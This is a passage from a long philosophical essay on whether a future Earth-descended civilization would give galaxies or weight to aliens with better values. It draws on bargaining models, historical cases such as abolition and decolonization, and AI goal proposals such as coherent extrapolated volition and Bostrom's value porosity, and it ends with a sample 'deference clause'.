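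One reply is to change the purpose of the agreement. Followers of Immanuel Kant, such as T. M. Scanlon, ask which principles we could justify to each person, not what each person could extract from the others. Philip Cook goes further and would include anyone with whom we can share goals, even if they cannot make rational agreements. People share goals with children, for example, and he argues that these relationships create duties. Aliens confined to one planet could probably share some goals with our descendants, such as working out the history of life there, even if they had nothing to trade. A dead civilization could no longer share goals, though our descendants might finish something it had begun.

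Other philosophers have tried to protect the weak while keeping self-interest as the starting point. Lawrence Becker proposes a kind of insurance, in which everyone contributes to support those who turn out to need care. Civilizations that had never met another would have reason to want something similar, since none would know whether it would be the stronger or the weaker party. But they cannot make an agreement before they meet, and once they do, the stronger one will know that it doesn't need the insurance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for people who already know they are healthy.

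Andrew Cohen suggests that a third party could help protect the weak. Suppose Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko. Jane then has a self-interested reason to treat Rosko well. Similarly, a powerful civilization could refuse to trade with our descendants unless they spared a weak species. The species' safety would then depend on how much its patron cared about it, and the patron might drop the demand in return for better terms on something else.

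The Kantian replies make a good case that our descendants would have duties to the powerless. But a purely self-interested civilization could understand these arguments and ignore them, which leaves open how much such a civilization would give up.

### Bargaining over a hundred galaxies

Suppose two civilizations claim the same 100 galaxies, and each cares only about how many it gets. A war would destroy 30 of them, and the stronger civilization expects to win 80 percent of the remaining 70. Its fallback, meaning what it can expect if they fail to agree, is therefore 56 galaxies, and the weaker civilization's is 14.

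The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. If the stronger side takes *x* galaxies, that product is

(x − 56)(100 − x − 14).

The product is 4 × 26 = 104 if *x* is 60, and 24 × 6 = 144 if *x* is 80. It is greatest when *x* is 71, at 15 × 15 = 225. So they split the galaxies 71 to 29, and each gets its fallback plus half of the 30 galaxies that war would have destroyed. Gauthier's rule about concessions gives the same split, as does the rule he replaced it with in 2013.

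Now suppose that the two are much less equal. War would destroy only 1 percent of the galaxies, and the stronger side expects 99 percent of the rest. The fallbacks are 98.01 and 0.99, and the split is about 98.5 to 1.5. In general, if war destroys a fraction *L* and the stronger side expects a share *s* of what survives, the weaker side's share is

(1 − s)(1 − L) + L/2.

The first term is what the weaker side could win by fighting, and the second is half of what the two sides would save by not fighting. A civilization that could not hold a single galaxy but could ruin 30 before losing would still get 15. A weak civilization that expected to bargain would therefore have reason to increase the damage it could do.

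Resource-satiable values make the stronger side only slightly more generous in the first case. If it values galaxies by the square root of their number while the weaker side's values stay linear, its share falls from 71 to about 70.6. Such values matter more if the outcome of the war is uncertain. If the stronger side has an 80 percent chance of getting all 70 surviving galaxies and a 20 percent chance of getting none, it would consider fighting no better than having 45 galaxies for certain, and its share would fall to about 64.5.

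Gauthier's condition would help the weaker side more. Suppose the stronger civilization had settled 60 galaxies and the weaker one 40, and neither had taken anything from the other. Gains from threatening war would not count, so each would keep what it had, and the stronger side would give up the 11 galaxies it could have extracted.

If the other party has no power, *L* is 0 and *s* is 1, so it gets nothing. Dead civilizations and those too distant to ever affect our descendants are in this position. A species confined to one planet has almost no power. It might sell its art or knowledge if our descendants couldn't simply copy them, whereas a dead civilization has no way to withhold its records.

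Self-interest alone would therefore lead our descendants to concede a lot to near-equals and very little to much weaker civilizations. They would concede nothing to aliens who could not affect them, unless they accepted evidential cooperation, in which an agent cooperates because its choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will do the same. Equally powerful aliens would get the same concessions whether their values were superior or worthless.

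### Would mature civilizations fight?

The bargaining example assumes that the two sides reach a deal, which Soares expects of any two civilizations that have reached the limits of technology. He considers the objection that humans often fight wars that are foreseeably not worth it, and answers that ways of finding profitable deals are another useful technology that ambitious spacefaring species would likely discover.

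In the first case above, any division that gives the stronger side between 56 and 86 galaxies should be better for both sides than a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon examined why even rational leaders might fail to reach such a deal. The two reasons he thought most important are that leaders have reason to misrepresent what they alone know about their strength, and that they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. He gave less weight to a third, that some prizes cannot be divided, and two civilizations could easily divide a hundred galaxies.

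Suppose two civilizations must divide 100 galaxies. The stronger one expects to get 80 percent of what survives a war, while the weaker one, which is either better armed than it looks or overconfident, expects 60 percent. If war would destroy 30 galaxies, they expect to get 56 and 42 by fighting. That adds up to 98, so a peaceful division can still satisfy both. If war would destroy only one galaxy, they expect about 79 and 59, which adds up to more than 100, so no division can satisfy both. Peace therefore depends on war being very destructive or on each side having a good idea of the other's strength.

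Soares's assumption about technology helps with both. If no civilization had an easy way to destroy a rival, a war would probably be long and wasteful, and physics would limit what kind of weapon anyone could hide. But a civilization could still hide how many weapons it had. In the grabby aliens model, the largest territories contain 300 times as many galaxies as the smallest, and a neighbour would see the far side of a territory as it was hundreds of millions of years earlier.

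### Promises across light-years

Commitment looks like the harder problem at these distances. Suppose two civilizations agree to split their 100 galaxies 71 to 29, but the stronger one is growing faster. Eventually it could win 99 percent of the galaxies in a war that destroyed only one, and it could then demand a new split of 98.5 to 1.5. If the weaker side sees this coming, it may prefer to fight now, while it could still get 14 galaxies. Both would be better off if the first agreement lasted, but the stronger side has no way to show that it will still honour the agreement when it no longer has to.

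Fearon also discusses disputes over things that are themselves a source of power, such as strategic territory. Even if our descendants admired an alien civilization's values and wanted to be generous, they might hesitate to cede galaxies if they did not entirely trust it to leave them alone. Each galaxy they ceded would make the aliens stronger and a later demand harder to resist. The safest galaxies to cede would be those about to lose contact with the rest of our descendants' territory, because nobody could use them against our descendants. But our descendants would never find out what the aliens did there, so they could not attach conditions to the gift.

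Enforcement would be extremely slow. If the centres of two civilizations are 200 million light-years apart and one breaks a promise at its centre, the news will take 200 million years to reach the other's centre. A fleet travelling at 80 percent of light speed would then need another 250 million years to arrive. By then the cheat would have had 450 million years to use whatever it took, or slightly longer given the expansion of space. Such a late punishment might still deter a civilization that plans billions of years ahead. But the injured side might have little to gain from a war by that time, and a cheat could count on that.

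Mature civilizations might make their promises credible by stationing inspectors and forces in each other's territory, or by jointly building machines that enforce a treaty locally. The stronger side would have to let forces or machines it did not control guard its own galaxies. It might agree out of self-interest if a credible promise could prevent a war that would destroy 30 galaxies. It would have much less reason to agree if the war would destroy only one.

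### Norms, domination and votes

A 2026 response to Bostrom contrasts norms with domination and defines norms as standards that several parties understand and expect each other to follow. Norms last because the parties enforce them on one another or show mutual restraint, not because one party can easily impose them.

A border that splits 100 galaxies 71 to 29 could be a norm, since each side can make the other regret crossing it. A split of 98.5 to 1.5 is close to domination, because the stronger side would lose only about one galaxy by imposing its terms through war. When a civilization spares a helpless species, there is no norm between them either, because the species does nothing to uphold it. But strong civilizations could hold each other to such a norm. If a hundred expanding civilizations expected each other to spare inhabited planets, and refused to trade with any that did not, weak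 species would benefit from a rule they could not enforce.

A stronger civilization could also give weaker ones votes in common decisions, and much would then depend on how it counted the votes. Bostrom lists eight schemes as illustrations without endorsing any. Each scheme's likely supporters are fairly easy to guess, and most of the schemes would reward some kind of manipulation.

| Who or what gets votes | Who would favour it | How to get more votes |
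|---|---|---|
| Each person | Civilizations with many small minds | Copy people |
| Each country | Civilizations divided into many states | Split states in two |
| Each civilization | Small or weak civilizations | Declare a region independent |
| Each joule of free energy | Holders of many galaxies | Expand faster |
| Each computing operation | Civilizations with efficient computers | Run pointless calculations |
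| Earlier civilizations get extra | The oldest civilizations | Fake an early origin |
| More powerful civilizations get extra | The strongest civilizations | Build more weapons |
| Certain kinds of preferences get extra | Those who already have them | Change one's preferences, or pretend to |

The bargaining example shows which of these voting rules a self-interested civilization might accept. Suppose the two sides divide their 100 galaxies in proportion to votes. In the first case, both would prefer voting to war if the stronger side had between 56 and 86 percent of the votes, and allotting votes by energy might well put it in that range. With one vote for each civilization, the stronger side would get 50 galaxies, six fewer than it expects from fighting. In the second case, it would insist on at least 98 percent, so it would probably accept only votes allotted by power or energy. The stronger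 side would be deferring if it accepted equal votes anyway because the weaker side thought them fair.

Bostrom thinks a newcomer should let others decide how much its votes count, but he also says cosmic norms might reflect preferences weighted by power or resources. If they did, a weak newcomer that followed his advice would accept a small share of the votes, while the strongest civilizations would follow the same norms and give up little or nothing.

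Powerful human states have accepted equal votes mainly where those votes have little effect. Every member of the United Nations has one vote in the General Assembly, but most of its resolutions are not binding. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

### Kindness to the weak

Soares does not think our descendants would need any of these incentives. He expects them not to be cruel to aliens, even those too weak to fight back. As people have gained power and knowledge, they have come to care about a wider range of beings, and he thinks they did this by developing sympathies they already had. He thinks it would be strange for their descendants to root those sympathies out.

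He is less hopeful about aliens. He tentatively guesses that many would trade with us grudgingly and kill us if we were weaker, while a smaller number would be friendly. He thinks humans became kind through an unusual combination of circumstances: our ancestors depended on people outside their families, they could not calculate exactly when helping someone would benefit them, and natural selection has not had time to narrow our sympathies again.

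That explanation weakens his prediction about our descendants. A technologically mature civilization could calculate very precisely when kindness was to its advantage. Its less scrupulous settlements might also expand faster and, over billions of years, come to outnumber the rest. Kindness might survive only if the civilization deliberately protected it.

Our treatment of animals is also evidence against Soares. Hume thought humans already stood in the same relation to animals as they would to his imaginary species. Concern for animals has grown greatly since Hume's time, but so has farming, and people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Soares could reply that people eat meat because they like it and it is cheap, and that a mature civilization could satisfy any such taste without hurting anyone.

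This reply has some force, because sparing weak aliens would require so little. Suppose the territory in the earlier case, with about a hundred native species, has 100,000 galaxies of a hundred billion stars each. Leaving each species its own star would mean giving up one part in a hundred trillion of the territory, and even very faint sympathy might be enough for that. Giving each species a whole galaxy would take 0.1 percent. If only one civilization in a million expands, the territory would have about a million species, too many for each to get a galaxy, but leaving them their stars would still take only one part in ten billion.

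So Soares is probably right if being kind means leaving weak aliens their home and not hurting them. Ceding regions to them would be a much larger concession, and a kind civilization might not defer to them at all. Soares suggests, though he is very unsure, that the future might go much better if humans guided the development of a young alien species and taught it about friendship. A civilization that did this would be replacing the aliens' values with its own.

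### What powerful states have given up

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is probably the best-known case of a powerful state making a large sacrifice for foreigners who could not have forced it to. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimate that between 1807 and 1867 Britain gave up about 1.8 percent of its national income a year to the campaign and lost about 5,000 lives. The total over the sixty years was more than one year's income. A civilization with ten billion galaxies that gave up 1.8 percent of them would give up 180 million.

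Some historians explain abolition by self-interest. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against the slave trade when its Caribbean plantations were declining and its industrial economy no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Self-interest explains the later naval campaign better than it explains the ban, because once Britain had stopped its own planters from importing enslaved people, it had a commercial reason to stop their competitors in Cuba and Brazil from doing so. But if Kaufmann and Pape's estimate is roughly right, Britain sacrificed far more than this motive would justify.

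They give most of the credit for the campaign to religious reformers who wanted to rid their own society of sin, and who at important moments held the balance between rival parties in Parliament. They don't attribute it to Britons coming to respect Africans' values. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it paid £20 million to compensate slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. It later cited suppressing the slave trade as a reason for annexing Lagos. The campaign shows that a determined minority can make a powerful society give up a great deal for moral reasons, but those reasons came from the minority's own values.

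Decolonization was a much larger transfer of control. By the United Nations' count, about 750 million people, almost a third of the world's population, lived in dependent territories in 1945, and more than 80 former colonies have since become independent. In *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002), Neta Crawford contends that ethical arguments played a large part in this. In her account, critics spent centuries attacking first slavery and forced labour and then colonial rule itself, until governments could no longer present empire as normal or good.

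The rival explanation is that empires stopped being worth keeping. The Second World War had exhausted Britain and France, the United States and the Soviet Union opposed the old empires for their own reasons, and colonized people made their countries increasingly hard to govern. Portugal's case supports this view. The country fought to keep its African colonies until 1974, and gave them up after army officers who were tired of the war overthrew the government.

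But earlier empires had also faced revolts that were expensive to suppress, and had often responded with more force or lost the territory to another empire. In 1960 the UN General Assembly voted 89 to 0 to declare that colonialism should end, with Britain, France and Portugal abstaining. Governments that still held colonies were apparently unwilling to defend colonial rule in an open vote, which is hard to explain by expense alone. Both explanations are probably partly right, since moral arguments made repression harder to justify and resistance made it more expensive.

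Neither case closely resembles ceding galaxies to aliens because their values are superior. The British and French did not leave their colonies because they thought Indian or Algerian values were better than their own. Colonized people could also strike, fight and appeal to principles their rulers claimed to hold, whereas a surrounded species might be unable to do any of these, and a dead civilization could not.

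Colonial powers also gave up land most readily where few of their own people had settled. France fought for almost eight years to keep Algeria, which had about a million European settlers. In the United States and Australia, settlers came to outnumber the original inhabitants. Many of their descendants now accept that taking the land was a grave injustice, but they have kept most of it. An Earth-descended civilization that came to admire alien values only after filling its galaxies with its own people would be in a similar position.

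## Writing deference into the goal set for the future

A civilization might find it easier to give up galaxies if its founders had set some aside before anyone lived in them. Seth Baum and Andrea Owe of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute consider this in their preprint *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (2022), as part of the broader question of what humans should do with the cosmos if they ever become able to remake it.

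In one thought experiment, a genie grants humanity a single wish. The genie can do anything physics allows but can't do moral reasoning of its own. Humans could tell it to maximize expected utility, but they couldn't tell it to do whatever is right. If they wanted the genie to respect alien values, they would have to spell out in the wish what that meant.

### Preserving Earth and optimizing the rest

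The wish raises what Baum and Owe call the Difficult Question, which is whether humans should replace themselves with something superior in every morally relevant way if every human would die as a result. Humans did not evolve to be as morally valuable as possible, so a genie told to maximize welfare might turn human bodies into something better at experiencing it. Many people think it is good to make things better, but they also think that human extinction would be a terrible loss and that nobody should have to bring about the death of everyone they love.

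Baum and Owe propose a compromise, the Earth-Cosmos Binary. Humans would preserve Earth and some of its surroundings for life from Earth, and "radically optimize" everything else within reach, rearranging it completely to suit some standard of value. They leave open where the boundary should be, which standard to use, and what should happen inside the preserve. Neither side would have to give up much, since even a preserve covering the whole Milky Way would leave nearly all of the reachable cosmos for optimization. Earth would also survive if the optimizers made a mistake and filled the rest of the cosmos with something worthless, such as smiley faces. The compromise might also prevent a war between people who want to build such powerful technology and people who fear it.

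Some would object even to preserving Earth, since something better could replace it. Others, including the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston, see value in natural processes even where nothing lives, which counts against remaking lifeless worlds. Baum and Owe reply that turning Earth into another dead planet would be almost unthinkable, so turning dead planets into something like Earth seems clearly good. They consider the case for their compromise strong but not definitive.

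They also describe several variants:

- As optimization spreads outward, the optimizers may discover better methods. They could leave the inner regions as they were and use the new methods only farther out, which would produce nested shells around Earth.
- People with different values could each get a slice of the cosmos to optimize in their own way.
- Inhabited planets and other special places could become preserves of their own, so that a map of the cosmos would look like Swiss cheese. Baum and Owe compare alien inhabitants to Indigenous peoples on Earth, and hope that humans would treat them better.

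In all of these, the values that shape the optimized regions come from Earth. Baum and Owe suspect that this is a bias, much like favouring one's own species, so they consider what should happen if some alien civilization had values superior to everyone else's. A second wave of optimization could then spread from that civilization's home and redo the first wave's work everywhere outside the preserves. Alternatively, several civilizations could each shape the region around their own home.

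Whether superior alien values could prevail without Earth's deference depends on which side is more powerful. More powerful aliens could impose their values by force, though Baum and Owe wonder why such aliens would not have remade the visible universe already. Roughly equal civilizations would have to negotiate, but they think rough equality would be an unlikely coincidence. If Earth's side were stronger, the alien values would prevail only if it chose to defer, and humans "may need to build this deference into their answer" to the question of what to do with the cosmos. Baum and Owe write that this would take generosity and high-mindedness, and that it is unclear whether humans would accept it. They also see no obvious way to judge between unfamiliar value systems.

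Equality may be more likely than they suggest, since civilizations at technological maturity would all face the same physical limits. The second wave is a bigger problem. By the time it arrived, the optimized regions might contain trillions of minds with as good a claim to stay there as humans have to stay on Earth. The second wave would replace these minds, which Baum and Owe's nested shells would avoid doing. Applying alien values only to galaxies that nobody was using yet would be more consistent, but it would require keeping some galaxies empty.

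Most settlers would be too far away to get a message home, so they could not ask Earth what to do if they met a civilization with better values. Every ship would therefore have to carry the rule for deferring.

### What humans would want if they knew more

Humans might also build in deference without mentioning aliens, by setting the goal to whatever people would want after reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes this goal for a superintelligent AI. In one of its examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would fulfill his request without giving him what he wants. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the same idea to everyone. The AI would do what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had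 grown up farther together.

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, settled wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. He also suggests that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If there were an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, he thinks that would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill people's lives with cheesecake. Later in the paper, he decides that such rules should not be among the AI's starting instructions, though people might choose to add them.

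With rules like these, an AI would be more likely to adopt the milder forms of deference. Sparing an inhabited planet would only require it to hold back. Handing over a million galaxies for a purpose no human understood would be more like filling people's lives with cheesecake.

### Whose wishes to extrapolate

Yudkowsky limits the *extrapolation base*, the set of beings whose wishes the AI would extrapolate, to humans alive when the process begins. Aliens would matter only as much as those humans, on reflection, cared about them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia entry on the proposal, gives three reasons for not including every sapient being in the universe.

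One objection to including aliens is that many of them might have horrifying wishes. The entry mentions ichneumon wasps, whose larvae eat other insects alive. The worry is more serious in a very large universe, where humans would be a vanishing fraction of all sapient beings and an AI built on Earth would end up serving almost entirely alien wishes. This is a reason to limit how much weight aliens get, but it doesn't show that they should get none. Our descendants could give alien wishes 5 percent of the total weight and still rule out torture.

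Another reason is that extrapolated humans can include aliens later if that turns out to be a good idea. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper treats chimpanzees the same way, leaving the majority to decide whether to extend citizenship to them. Postponing the decision has an advantage, because adding members is easier than removing them once they have a say in the decision.

Whether extrapolating human volition is enough depends on what makes alien values superior. The extrapolation should reveal their superiority if they are better by standards that humans would reach on reflection. But if they are closer to a truth that humans would never reach from where they start, extrapolated humans might see no reason to include the aliens who know it. Yudkowsky would say this can't happen, because on his theory what is right, for a given speaker, is whatever that speaker's extrapolated volition would favour. People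 who are less sure of that theory have reason to want another safeguard.

Arbital concedes that both kinds of argument against including animals prove too much, because an AI's builders could also use them to justify extrapolating only their own wishes. The builders could say that other humans' wishes might contain some spectacular horror, and that they would include everyone else later if that was right.

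The remaining reason is about power, since aliens are not here to protest or withdraw political support. Yudkowsky wants a proposal that people can agree on instead of fighting over who controls the AI, and "everyone now alive" is a simple group to settle on. The builders would endanger the project by excluding people who could obstruct it, but they can safely ignore distant aliens. Hume gave the same reason why justice would not restrain us from mistreating creatures too weak to resist. It explains why builders could get away with leaving aliens out, and it would stop applying as soon as an alien fleet arrived.

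It also fits poorly with the decision to include babies and isolated tribes, who cannot obstruct the project either. Arbital defends including them partly because it would be unkind to ignore powerless people, and partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. Aliens whose planet our descendants one day surround will live in that future too.

### Including every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret proposes extrapolating the wishes of all present and future sentient beings that the AI could affect. He asks readers to imagine a company that extrapolated only its chief executive's wishes, or only men's. The chief executive might care about everyone after enough reflection, but other people would not want to depend on that. Moret thinks animals and digital minds have even more reason to worry about depending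 on humans, given how humans treat animals on factory farms.

Moret's definition covers any sentient aliens within the AI's reach, although he does not focus on alien civilizations. The definition leaves out dead civilizations, civilizations too far away to affect, and aliens that feel nothing.

Moret responds to the problem of horrifying wishes by pointing out that the victims' wishes would count too. The wish to escape intense suffering is probably as strong as any wish can be, so he expects the victims to prevail over predators. This is a good answer to cruel wishes, but it doesn't help with merely worthless ones, such as those of a very numerous species that wants every galaxy full of nests.

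Another difficulty is that an AI aiming to satisfy whoever exists after it acts could create vast numbers of minds with easily satisfied wishes. Moret avoids this by having the AI act for those who exist at each moment and include new minds only once they exist. The beings already included then decide, through their extrapolated wishes, which minds to create. But this would not restrain aliens, who could multiply before our descendants met them. A civilization that made a thousand copies of each member just before contact would have about a thousand times as much weight.

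Moret's proposal would also give aliens weight because the AI's actions affect them, so superior values would get no more weight than worthless ones held by the same number of beings. Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to carry it out. An AI that created many digital minds but misjudged their suffering could cause a catastrophe, and people who preferred ordinary CEV might react against the attempt in ways that left nonhumans worse off.

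### Would reflection be enough?

CEV would lead to deference only if people would choose to defer after reflection. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought distinguishes two ways of wanting to do good. One person might devote their life to fighting poverty, believing this is best, but carry on even after learning that something else was better. Another might want to do whatever is best, and switch causes if they learned that another was better. Only the second attitude would lead a civilization to defer to aliens because their values were better. With the first, our descendants could create a very good future without ever considering what aliens thought of it.

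Forethought doubts that most powerful people will come to share an accurate view of what is good and act on it. People now agree about health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, they may want very different things. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot can end up at most 20 metres apart, but if they walk 100 miles, a one-degree difference in direction puts them nearly three kilometres apart. Aliens' values could diverge from ours in the same way, and would also have started out different.

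Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, and could simulate millions of years of further thought. But Forethought argues that people who began with different values, or chose different ways of reflecting, might still reach different conclusions without making any mistakes. Past moral progress is not very reassuring either, since much of it happened because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves, which chickens and dead civilizations can't do.

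Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) discusses an immortal dictator who controls everything. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. Or, if learning it would change what he wanted, he might choose not to learn it. A powerful civilization could similarly leave an alien archive unread in case the archive contained a good argument for giving up galaxies.

The same paper considers whether great wealth would make people more moral. Suppose that each further galaxy someone spends on themselves matters less, while each galaxy they spend on doing good matters as much as the last. With *x* galaxies for themselves and *y* for moral purposes, their total satisfaction might be

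100√x + y.

They would keep 2,500 of the ten billion galaxies for themselves and spend the rest on moral purposes, since beyond that point they would get more from spending another galaxy on morality. Forethought replies that these purposes could be misguided, and that people might build endless temples to their favourite god. A civilization like that could be especially reluctant to defer, because it might think it wrong to give up its temples, even if it would easily give up galaxies used for luxuries.

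### Following distant minds by design

Bostrom's 2014 paper describes ways to design an AI's goal to take alien values into account. He calls the approach a "Hail Mary", after the long, desperate pass in American football, because it is meant for use if nobody has worked out how to give an AI a goal like CEV. The AI would be guided by AIs it believes exist elsewhere, in the hope that some of them have values close to human ones. The aim is to protect humans, but people who wanted to defer to aliens for other reasons could use the same methods.

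In the earliest version, the AI would copy whatever it thinks alien AIs build, so it would need a way to judge which copies are close enough. To us, a large person is more like a small person than like a cylinder of the large person's size and mass, but a crude physical measure might rank the cylinder closer. In another version, the AI imagines an alien AI receiving a message that describes the situation here and asks for a program to run here. It then acts on its best guess about the reply. This leaves the difficult work of specifying values to the aliens, but the AI would have to guess the reply accurately.

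Bostrom then introduces *value porosity*. A porous value concerns a huge volume of space but takes few resources to satisfy in any one place. An example is the wish for alien AIs to make the "cookie" mentioned earlier, which could be just a small data file. Leaving out a tiny extra term and the case where the main goal goes badly, the AI would maximize

U = U₁(1 + γU₂).

U₁ is how well the AI achieves its main goal, U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie, and γ is the importance of the cookies. Suppose that γ is 0.1 and U₁ is the number of galaxies that the AI uses for its main goal, starting at 100 billion. If giving up galaxies persuades 1 percent of alien AIs to make a cookie, U₂ rises from 0 to 0.01 and the expression in brackets rises to 1.001. The AI would therefore give up as many as 100 million galaxies. Bostrom's figure of a billion looks like a slip, since his formula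 gives a tenth of that.

Even if every alien AI made a cookie, the brackets would reach only 1.1, and the AI would give up at most 9 percent of its galaxies. In general, the most it would give up is

γ / (1 + γ).

Its builders could therefore decide in advance how far it would go. Setting γ at 1 would raise the limit to half.

The trade has several weaknesses. An alien AI could gain influence by making copies of itself, so Bostrom suggests counting only AIs that arose independently. An alien AI might then gain by preventing others from arising. If very many AIs took part, each one's influence could shrink until it was worth no more than the cookie, so he suggests dealing only with a fixed number of the closest AIs. And if many civilizations wanted the same kind of cookie, each might leave the others to provide it.

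The arrangement also relies on cooperation between agents that never interact, which many decision theorists reject. It rewards whoever makes cookies, regardless of their values. Bostrom suggests favouring AIs with a certain kind of origin if that origin tends to go with better values, but nobody knows whether any kind does. For a civilization that wants to defer to superior values, the useful part of the proposal is probably the limit on how much the civilization can give away.

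### A parliament with alien seats

Bostrom has also proposed a parliamentary model for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely they think it is to be true. The delegates bargain, and delegates who care intensely about one issue can use most of their influence on it. Arbital suggests that CEV could work similarly, so that a small group of vegans could protect animals if most other people didn't care much either way.

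Alien values could have delegates too, and their number could rise with the evidence for those values. Suppose our descendants are initially 1 percent confident that a civilization's values are better than their own. They apply the test described earlier, taking alien conclusions they reject at first and thinking them through without reading the aliens' arguments. They expect to end up agreeing with 90 percent of these conclusions if the alien values are better, and with 50 percent if they are not. Each conclusion they come to accept then multiplies the odds that the alien values are better by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each one they still reject multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

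| Conclusions they come to accept, out of 20 | Share of seats for alien values |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 16% |
| 17 | 64% |
| 18 | 94% |

Two more agreements would turn the aliens' small minority of seats into an overwhelming majority, because the calculation treats the twenty questions as independent. If they were really variations on five questions, the evidence would count for only a quarter as much, and eighteen agreements would give the aliens 6 percent of the seats instead of 94. Our descendants might not know how independent the questions were, so they would have good reason to limit the number of alien seats however well the test went.

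They would also have to decide what happens if the delegates fail to agree. One version of the model assumes that a random delegate would then become dictator. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with showing why this is dangerous. Suppose 1 percent of delegates want to create a hell that is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the best future is worth 1, everyone else can expect

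0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

from a random dictator. They would do better to accept any outcome worth nothing at all, so the 1 percent could demand every galaxy in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out starting from a random dictator. The danger would be greater in a parliament with alien seats, because nobody could be sure what every alien species wanted. It would be safer to leave galaxies empty while the delegates disagreed about them, so that a hostile delegation could not use the chance of becoming dictator as a threat.

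### A sample clause

A *deference clause* is a provision, in the goal set for the future, to give weight to outside values under stated conditions. One that used these ideas might read:

> 1. *Reserve.* Settlers shall leave empty one in ten of the galaxies they reach outside the Local Group.
> 2. *Trigger.* A review begins when settlers identify a source of values that arose independently of Earth. This may be a living civilization, the records of a dead one, or a civilization whose views they can only infer.
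> 3. *Evidence.* Three panels shall work separately and without seeing the source's arguments. Each shall draw questions by lot from those on which the source and the settlers disagree. The source qualifies if every panel comes to agree with it on at least four-fifths of the questions that panel drew. No panel may report for at least a million years.
> 4. *Scope.* Qualifying sources may together receive up to the whole reserve. Settlers shall cede galaxies to a source that can take possession of them, and otherwise run the galaxies as the source would wish. Sources known only by inference may receive at most 1 percent of the reserve. No transfer may cause extreme suffering or displace anyone.
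> 5. *Exit.* The first transfer shall be 1 percent of the reserve. Settlers shall examine the results before each further transfer, and their authority to continue lapses unless they renew it. Settlers who stop a transfer may not use the galaxies themselves.

A civilization with ten billion galaxies would reserve a billion, and its first transfer would be ten million. The exact numbers are arbitrary, although one in ten is close to the 9 percent limit in Bostrom's example. Even a genie that could not reason morally could follow most of these instructions, because the panels would make the difficult moral judgements.

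The clause covers only what our descendants would give up because they thought another civilization's values were better. A powerful neighbour might demand much more in a negotiation, and a surrounded species would have a claim to its home whether or not it passed the test.

### False claimants

An offer of a billion galaxies would attract impostors. Suppose that one claimant in a thousand really has better values, and that a panel passes 90 percent of genuine claimants and 5 percent of the others. With one panel, fewer than 2 percent of the claimants who passed would be genuine. If claimants had to pass two panels, about 25 percent would be, and with three, about 85 percent. These figures hold only if the panels' mistakes are independent, and three panels from the same culture might all be fooled by the same trick.

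Living civilizations could study our descendants and write whatever answers the panels seemed likely to reach. Drawing questions by lot would not help much against a civilization that could predict human reflection in general, since it could answer honestly on everything except the one question where it wanted to mislead. A civilization that died out before life appeared on Earth could not have tailored its records to humans and would have nothing to gain from doing so. It might therefore be the most trustworthy claimant, though it could not press its claim.

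Some impostors might come from Earth. A religious or political movement could forge alien records, or claim to have inferred a distant civilization that shares its views. Requiring an independent origin would rule out forgeries if the settlers could detect them, but an inferred civilization would give them nothing to examine. That is the reason for limiting inferred civilizations to a hundredth of the reserve.

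Arbital suggests another filter. If CEV for all of humanity gave a result that the AI's builders found too horrible to allow, they could run it again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's wishes if given unchecked power. A deference clause could likewise exclude any source that would give no weight to others in the same position. Such a source would have little ground to object, since it would be treated as it would treat others. But the filter would also exclude a civilization that had found the moral truth and, for that reason, saw no need to listen to anyone.

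### Mistakes that nobody can undo

If our descendants ceded a galaxy to the wrong civilization, they might never get it back. Transferring galaxies in small steps would help only while our descendants could still see the results and respond, so they should start with galaxies that will remain in contact for a long time. But this would make them less secure, because the safest galaxies to give a possible rival are those about to lose contact. If the values came from a civilization that was dead or known only by inference, there would be no rival, and our descendants could start close to home.

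Refusing to defer to a source that really had better values could also be a permanent mistake, and a harder one to notice. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. Even most people who wanted to abolish slavery in 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. He considers appointing a Last Judge, who would look at what the AI was going to do and answer only yes or no. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who look ahead in this way and are horrified by the lack of glorious deaths in battle.

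Settlers who examined the first transfers could make the same mistake, because a galaxy that followed superior values might look pointless or disgusting to them. But if they never looked, they could miss a disaster. To address both problems, the source, or scholars of its records, could predict before each transfer what the galaxy would be like, including how much its inhabitants would suffer. The settlers would then stop further transfers if those predictions failed, rather than if they disliked what they saw.

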